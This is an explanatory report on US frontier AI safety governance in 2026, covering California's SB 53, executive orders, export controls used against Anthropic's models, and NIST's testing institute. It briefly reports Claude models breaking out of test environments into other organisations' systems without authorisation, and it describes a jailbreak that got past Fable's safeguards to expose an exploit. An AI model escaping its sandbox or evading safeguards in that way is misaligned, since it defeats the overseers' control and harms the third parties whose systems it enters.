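# Federal rules, company commitments and the AI Safety Institute in US frontier AI safety

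## The difference between a rule, a standard and a promise

Frontier AI safety is the effort to keep the most capable artificial intelligence models from causing large-scale harm. In the United States, the companies that build these models do most of that work under documents they wrote themselves. Congress has not passed a law that sets safety requirements for the models, but a few states have. There are also presidential orders to federal agencies, technical guidance from a small institute in the Commerce Department, and public pledges by the companies. News reports often call all of these "rules" or "standards", but companies risk legal penalties for ignoring only some of them.

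### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Current examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that lawmakers want the term to cover a small group of models that could pose unusually serious risks. The line is hard to draw because a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one excludes dangerous ones.

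Laws most commonly draw the line by computing power, according to the think tank Third Way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later rounds of training, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill whose July 2026 text Rep. Trahan's office published, uses the same number. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. This is relevant in California because state officials must review the definition every year and consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them.

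Under the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A model can therefore be a frontier model in California but fall outside the federal category, or the reverse.

SB 53 also contains an unusually exact account of the harms that safety measures are meant to prevent. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of several kinds of conduct by the model:

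- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Some of this conduct has already occurred on a smaller scale. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software security flaws, and the announcement alarmed officials in Washington. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports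 that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

Federal agencies now concentrate more on the misuse of models than on models escaping control. The Commerce Department's institute lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its focus on its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes making a model's behaviour fit human values, towards AI security, which includes protecting systems from attack.

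### Terms that recur

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and does not by itself make the model safer. Evaluators might give a model a simulated company network and measure how far it breaks in, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help, a difference known as "uplift".

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm. Some safeguards limit what the model will answer, such as training it to refuse requests for weapon designs or filtering out such requests. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model does. A thief who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its refusals.

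Developers usually describe evaluations and safeguards in a system card, a report they publish with a new model. System cards began as a voluntary practice. California's SB 53 now requires a transparency report with each new frontier model and allows a developer to put the required information in its system card.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It matters here because the binding rules on frontier safety are state rules, and Congress could remove them without replacing them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from early June 2026 that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. After President Trump issued his December 2025 order against state AI laws (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025), the Justice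 Department had to go to court, where it intervened in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado statute.

"Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but in US government documents it now means ordinary AI. An order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for the new term (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*), and the change of name did not alter what any company must do. Within a day, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence*.

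### Six degrees of legal force

A **statute** has the most force of the texts considered here. A legislature passes it, and the state can enforce it with penalties or orders. SB 53, the AI example, requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, a company sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a company that does not comply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Maldonado counts three US states with statutes on the most capable models.

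An **agency regulation** binds companies too, but an agency can usually issue one only if a statute gives it the power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the two forms. Agencies can draw on their own experts and update a regulation far more easily than Congress can amend a statute. But a regulation has less democratic legitimacy, and a court can strike it down on grounds that don't apply to statutes. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued in January 2025, shows how quickly an agency can reverse a regulation. It placed requirements on "controlled models", identified by the same threshold of 10^26 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). In May 2025, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, which did not require the vote of Congress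 needed to repeal a statute.

An **executive order** is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it binds agencies, not companies. Nearly every sentence in the June 2026 order, EO 14409, has an official as its subject. For example, the Secretary of the Treasury must form a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the Attorney General must prioritise certain prosecutions. Developers "would be able to" show their models to the government before release, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

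Only Congress can grant new powers to regulate AI, but agencies already have some authority that applies to AI companies, and a president can direct them to use it. An NPR report carried by Prairie Public therefore goes a little too far in concluding that any regulation of the technology would have to come from Congress. In June 2026, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

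**Guidance** is a government document that recommends practices, with no penalty for ignoring them. NIST's draft guidance on how to evaluate uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. A developer that disagrees with the final version can ignore it without breaking any law, though the company might lose some credibility with customers or officials.

A **voluntary consensus standard** has much the same effect as guidance, but private standards bodies write it, through committees where companies and other interested parties negotiate the text. Companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Standards for AI testing are at an earlier stage. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that a task group in a consortium convened by NIST is writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it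 will give to the private bodies as a starting point.

The last category is the **company promise**, or voluntary commitment. The main current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies pledged in September 2026 to adopt internal controls and outside audits. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties or enforcement mechanism.

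This order ranks them by legal force, which is different from practical effect. A precise promise that a company keeps may do more for safety than a vague statute. The ranking matters most when keeping the promise hurts the company's business, because only a binding rule gives someone outside the company the power to make it comply.

### What NIST does and does not do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the AI institute, works on measurement and standards and has no general regulatory power. The word "standards" in its name misleads many readers, because some federal agencies issue standards that companies must obey. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares the much looser arrangements for AI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and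 prescribes national safety standards for vehicles. Unlike those vehicle standards, a NIST standard on AI is ordinarily not a binding rule.

NIST's preference for private standards is federal policy that predates the debate about AI. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 wrote into law an existing policy that federal agencies should rely on voluntary consensus standards, and gave NIST a coordinating role. The details are in Circular A-119, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its aims include drawing on private expertise and minimising the use of standards unique to government where an existing one would do (OMB, 2016). NIST lists promoting standards from non-government organisations among its objectives.

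The AI institute follows the same pattern. Its tasks are to develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards, and test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Texts of this kind can still acquire legal force if someone with authority adopts them. Legislatures and regulators often write standards into rules, and NIST keeps a database of the private standards that federal regulations incorporate. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on AI incident reporting if its terms are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state procedure. Once it has declared that choice,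 failing to meet the guidance violates California law and carries a state penalty, even if there is no federal penalty.

A standard can also become binding by contract, when a government department or private customer makes compliance a condition of sale. The AI institute already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a central federal purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the government buys AI. If an injured person sues a company for negligence, a judge or jury may also look at published guidance and industry standards to decide whether the company took reasonable care. A contract or lawsuit settles matters only between the parties involved, so neither turns guidance or a standard into a general rule for the whole industry.

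### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and a second group followed in September.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **November 2023:** The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which it placed inside NIST.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.
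- **3 June 2025:** Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* covered.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signed EO 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing certain models before release.
- **29 September 2026:** Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord with Trump.
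- **Autumn 2026:** The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name in use by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* appeared.

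## What federal law can require of frontier developers today

No US federal statute requires a company to obtain a licence, run a safety test or publish a plan for handling the risks in order to train a frontier model and release it to the public. President Trump nonetheless said in September 2026 that existing authorities give the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

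The two laws that come closest to authorizing federal requirements for frontier developers were written for other purposes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry to meet the needs of national defence, and the Biden administration used it to collect information about large models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports, and in June 2026 the Trump administration used it to force two models off the market. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue companies that deceive consumers, which matters here mainly when a developer breaks its own promises.

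### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War because it was worried about supplies. The president can use it to make companies fill government orders first, or to offer loans that raise production of critical goods. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Associated Press, 2026) describes how presidents have since used it outside wartime, for example for baby formula in 2022. The act also gives the government broad power to gather information. The government can demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether US industry can support national defence.

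Biden used this power in Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or planned to. These were large general-purpose models that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon, or that could easily be modified to be good at them. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

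Commerce began with a mandatory survey of companies on 26 January 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also runs export controls, proposed to replace the survey with a standing regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

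- current and planned training, and how the company protected it against attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company did in response;
- anything else that bore on the model's safety or on national security.

A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The burden was light by the industry's standards. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. The bureau would have kept the answers confidential, so the public would have learned little from them.

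The rule would have given officials early warning of new models, but it contained no safety standard. Companies would have had to report red-team results but not to run any particular test, and they could still have released a model with alarming results after reporting them. The legal basis helps explain this restraint. The act is about the industrial base, so the bureau had to connect each question to defence. It argued that the armed forces need models that work reliably and resist cyberattack, and that the government needs to know what adversaries could do with them. Those are reasonable grounds for asking companies questions, but they would be a much weaker basis for telling a company when it may sell a commercial product.

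The reporting duty did not last, because Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025 and so removed the instruction behind the rule. AGORA's entry for the proposal (2024) lists the rule as never finalised. The power to require information comes from the Defense Production Act itself, so another president could use it again as long as the act remains in force. Congress renews the act for limited periods. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January to 30 September 2026, and its *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would add five years.

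In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act for nearly the opposite purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted unrestricted military use of Claude, with or without Anthropic's consent. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the act to compel a company to supply a product it considered unsafe. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Basing safety rules on this act is risky because presidents can use it for whatever they think national defence requires, which may include removing a safeguard.

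### How export controls work

Under the Export Control Reform Act, Commerce can require a licence before controlled goods, software or technology go abroad, or before a foreign national receives controlled technology inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". The department normally publishes a list of what it controls, but it can also notify a single company privately that certain transactions now need a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, with no public comment. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains.

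Export controls had mostly affected AI through chips. The exception was the AI Diffusion Framework, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. Commerce announced the framework's rescission in May 2025 but did not complete the legal steps. A year later, GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect but enforcement staff had instructions to ignore it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the bureau planned to formally rescind the rule by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. When Commerce decided to act against a model in June 2026, it used a private letter instead of the published rule.

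### The order against Anthropic, June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

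Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026) relays his account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

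At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

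Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not mention the jailbreak. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique.

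Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the danger. It argued that every current model can be jailbroken somehow, so what matters is how much a given jailbreak unlocks. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak of Fable, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. In Anthropic's view, the reported technique allowed only routine defensive work. It also argued that recalling a model over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry if the government treated every company the same way.

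The company later tested this claim by giving the same task to several older and less capable models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its report on the test, says that every model produced the same demonstration of the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Sacks, by contrast, described the jailbreak as enough to make a cyber weapon work. The public evidence favours Anthropic on this narrow point, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to compare it with.

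Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, he allowed Mythos to go to a group of approved users, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension, while Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.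 It promised officials early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to supply computing power for government testing.

Anthropic says in the announcement that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI institute tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the protections that the order had treated as inadequate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown but was only peripherally involved in the decision.

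### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI restricted its next model in a similar way without a legal order. On 26 June the company announced GPT-5.6 Sol but gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says OpenAI did this at the government's request. It adds that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

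Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners had access while the institute evaluated the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and the company resolved them. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July.

No statute required OpenAI to wait for that approval. Trump's June order, EO 14409, had set up only a voluntary testing scheme. But when OpenAI received the request, a government order was keeping Anthropic's newest models offline, and OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of such orders makes the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. That seems right, even if OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate.

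The request to OpenAI, two weeks after the export order, suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. That is some evidence against the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic. But Hegseth had publicly celebrated the export order, and the government had reportedly not planned to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The government also made its request to OpenAI and discussed it with the company before launch, whereas it gave Anthropic less than ninety minutes to comply for products already in use.

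### Whether these powers are enough

The administration defends the order as urgent. Sacks describes it as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. An ordinary regulation requires public notice and comment, which would have been far too slow for a jailbreak in a model already on sale. The letter worked the same day, and within three weeks the government had a stronger safeguard and a promise of early access to future models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), otherwise sceptical of the order, accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

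The order's legality is less clear. Export rules cover "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights fit this description fairly well, but they stay on Anthropic's servers while users send questions and receive answers. To restrict that exchange, Commerce had to treat access to the model as an export, although it had taken the opposite position for years. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce did not yet have that power.

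One of two possible replies concerns distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets the rival extract the technology, then giving access may count as releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

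Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that a dangerous answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed for an attack tool. This is a better argument, but it supports only blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

The provisions that Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One concerns military intelligence users in a specific set of countries, yet the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Another allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that goes with that power (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer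 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. Rozenshtein considered the authority at least plausible on its face. He is probably right about the weights, but the case for controlling ordinary use of a model looks weak.

Even a lawful order of this kind would leave developers uncertain, because Commerce had not published the level of capability that would trigger one. The House members asked whether the ability that worried officials was unique to Anthropic's models, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Commerce could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing technical criteria in its list of controlled items, as Mayer Brown suggests. The scheme under EO 14409 had not resolved the uncertainty either by mid-October. The administration's framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) pointed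 out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

The procedure was just as uncertain. Lutnick's final letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Businesses that had built products on Fable had no warning and no say. Commerce had formal authority over the decision, but Transformer describes Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders competing to influence the president. Developers cannot prepare for decisions made this way, even if they may sometimes be right, and a company's connections may help it more than the safety of its model.

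Clearer criteria and a fair hearing would still leave a gap, because export law is about foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept Fable running for US citizens and permanent residents without fixing the jailbreak. The order would not have protected anyone from misuse by an American criminal or from an accident during testing at the company's own offices. Export law also gives Commerce no general power to make developers test models or adopt particular safeguards. Anthropic agreed to do both in a negotiation while Fable was offline. Officials can use the Defense Production Act to collect routine information about models, but Biden's rule would not have let them hold back a release because of what they learned.

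Anthropic itself wants the government to have a stronger power. It said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise concludes that Congress will have to set standards and a procedure if the federal government wants to switch models on and off. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would make developers show they were taking reasonable precautions and might involve federal courts in decisions to block a model. Trump's remark that existing authorities were adequate came during those talks, and Reuters took it as a sign that he would not sign such a bill.

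## The institute's mandate, money and independence

In June 2026, the Commerce Department had the legal power to take Anthropic's models off the market, but the institute, where its specialists in testing such models work, did not. The institute is a small office inside NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute. It can examine an unreleased model if the developer agrees and report its findings to the developer and other officials, but they don't have to act on them.

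### Founding and changes of name

The department announced the institute in November 2023, just after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Its first job was to work out how to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and to help develop technical standards. The EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* describes it as the federal government's central hub for this work, with a consortium of more than 280 members that included the major AI companies. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and it evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart.

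President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Within a week, the administration had dropped "safety" from the name, and on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He said the institute would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial AI systems secure.

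The institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, so the complaint about regulation fits it poorly. Lutnick had come closer to describing its work a week earlier, at an awards ceremony. ETCentric quotes him saying that people want somewhere to go with the question "Is this a safe model?"

Testing remained central to the institute's work under its new name. It leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, compares American models with those of adversaries, and checks foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission. That is a fair description of the testing work, but the institute must also serve as industry's main point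 of contact in the government and help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Because it both evaluates companies' models and defends those companies' interests overseas, it could be reluctant to publish unfavourable results.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST and the institute to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response plans and technical tools for handling AI failures. The plan's rationale, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's presentation *AI Incident Management* (2026), is that systems may fail and that prudent planning can limit the damage to critical services. More than 400 people joined the workshop that followed, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and NIST now plans to update its main guide to incident response.

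The institute took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026, after Trump told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence". The task list on its NIST page closely follows the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What the institute cannot do

The institute cannot license developers, inspect their offices or records, demand access to a model, or stop a release. Without a voluntary agreement, it can assess a model only after its public release. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download on 16 June, and the institute completed its assessment on 8 July (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). A warning at that stage can help people decide whether to use a model, but it cannot prevent them from obtaining it.

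Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute. The institute's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the export order against Anthropic.

The institute's existence is insecure too. Congress funds it but has not written its responsibilities into law, so the administration could rename it twice without a vote. A future administration could just as easily narrow its work or give that work to another agency. A bill before the House would establish the institute in law.

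Like the American institute, the UK AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer judges that it has more influence across its government. It contributes to regulators' work and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The American institute's lack of legal power therefore only partly explains its weakness.

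### Budget and staff

Congress gave the institute $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its work grew over the same period as it took on more foreign models and incident response. In 2026 it also received money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects and lent the institute $10 million over two years. Transformer counts half of the loan towards 2026, for a total of about $15 million that year.

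Published comparisons with the British institute's budget differ mainly because some include the loan and others do not. A November Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money. The last column below gives the British budget that each comparison implies.

| Comparison | US sum used | UK budget relative to US | Implied UK budget |
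|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, in ABC News | $10 million from Congress | About 8 times | About $80 million |
| Transformer | About $15 million, including half of the loan | Almost 6 times | Just under $90 million |

The two implied budgets are close, so the sources mostly agree about the UK. The one-eighth ratio is a better guide to lasting support because the loan covers only two years, while the ratio of about one-sixth better reflects what the American institute could spend in 2026.

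Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Together with the budget figures, this suggests that it has up to twice as much money per employee, which could pay for higher salaries or more computing power.

Salaries are a particular problem for the American institute. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". The institute has still attracted some excellent researchers. As of July, its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to get models to do what people intend.

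The British institute's larger budget may help explain why more of its findings reach the public. According to Transformer, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The American institute may have reported flaws privately, but outsiders have much less evidence that its testing makes models safer.

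Kratsios agreed at the hearing that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources". Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the House bill, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. That is slightly more than either estimate of the British budget.

### Changes of leadership in 2026

The institute had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Some officials thought the decision stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. The administration knew where Burns had worked when it appointed him. It is reasonable to worry about someone overseeing tests of a former employer's products, but the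 administration could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over in April. He resigned after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The Commerce Department gave no reason.

His temporary replacement was Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who also runs NIST. Financial Express said he would serve while the administration looked for a permanent director. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the institute still had none. Raman can keep the office running, but he also has a much larger agency to manage, and a temporary head is in a weak position to resist White House pressure or negotiate for funding.

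### The halt in published assessments

Before Fall left, the White House had begun to limit what the institute published. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let government scientists test their models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website within a week. The department did not explain why. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told the institute to remove the announcement while they finished the June executive order on frontier models.

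After Trump signed that order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The institute continued to test models internally. According to the Journal's sources, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. A White House national security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the institute.

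Despite the halt, the institute released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The assessment found that the model was probably the most capable available for download at its release, with overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The model would help with attacks on software, and its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model conducted jointly with the British institute.

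Both assessments concerned foreign models, so neither could embarrass an American company. NIST's list of AI news, which runs to late November, includes no later assessment of any model, but the list is incomplete and also omits the GLM-5.2 report. In August, members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped.

The institute has continued to publish guidance. In October it worked with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort of its kind. The draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November. The Associated Press therefore overstated the matter when it wrote that the institute had "stopped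 publishing its research". But the guidance covers how developers should test models, and the public still has no recent account from the institute of how the leading American models perform.

### Closer ties to the White House

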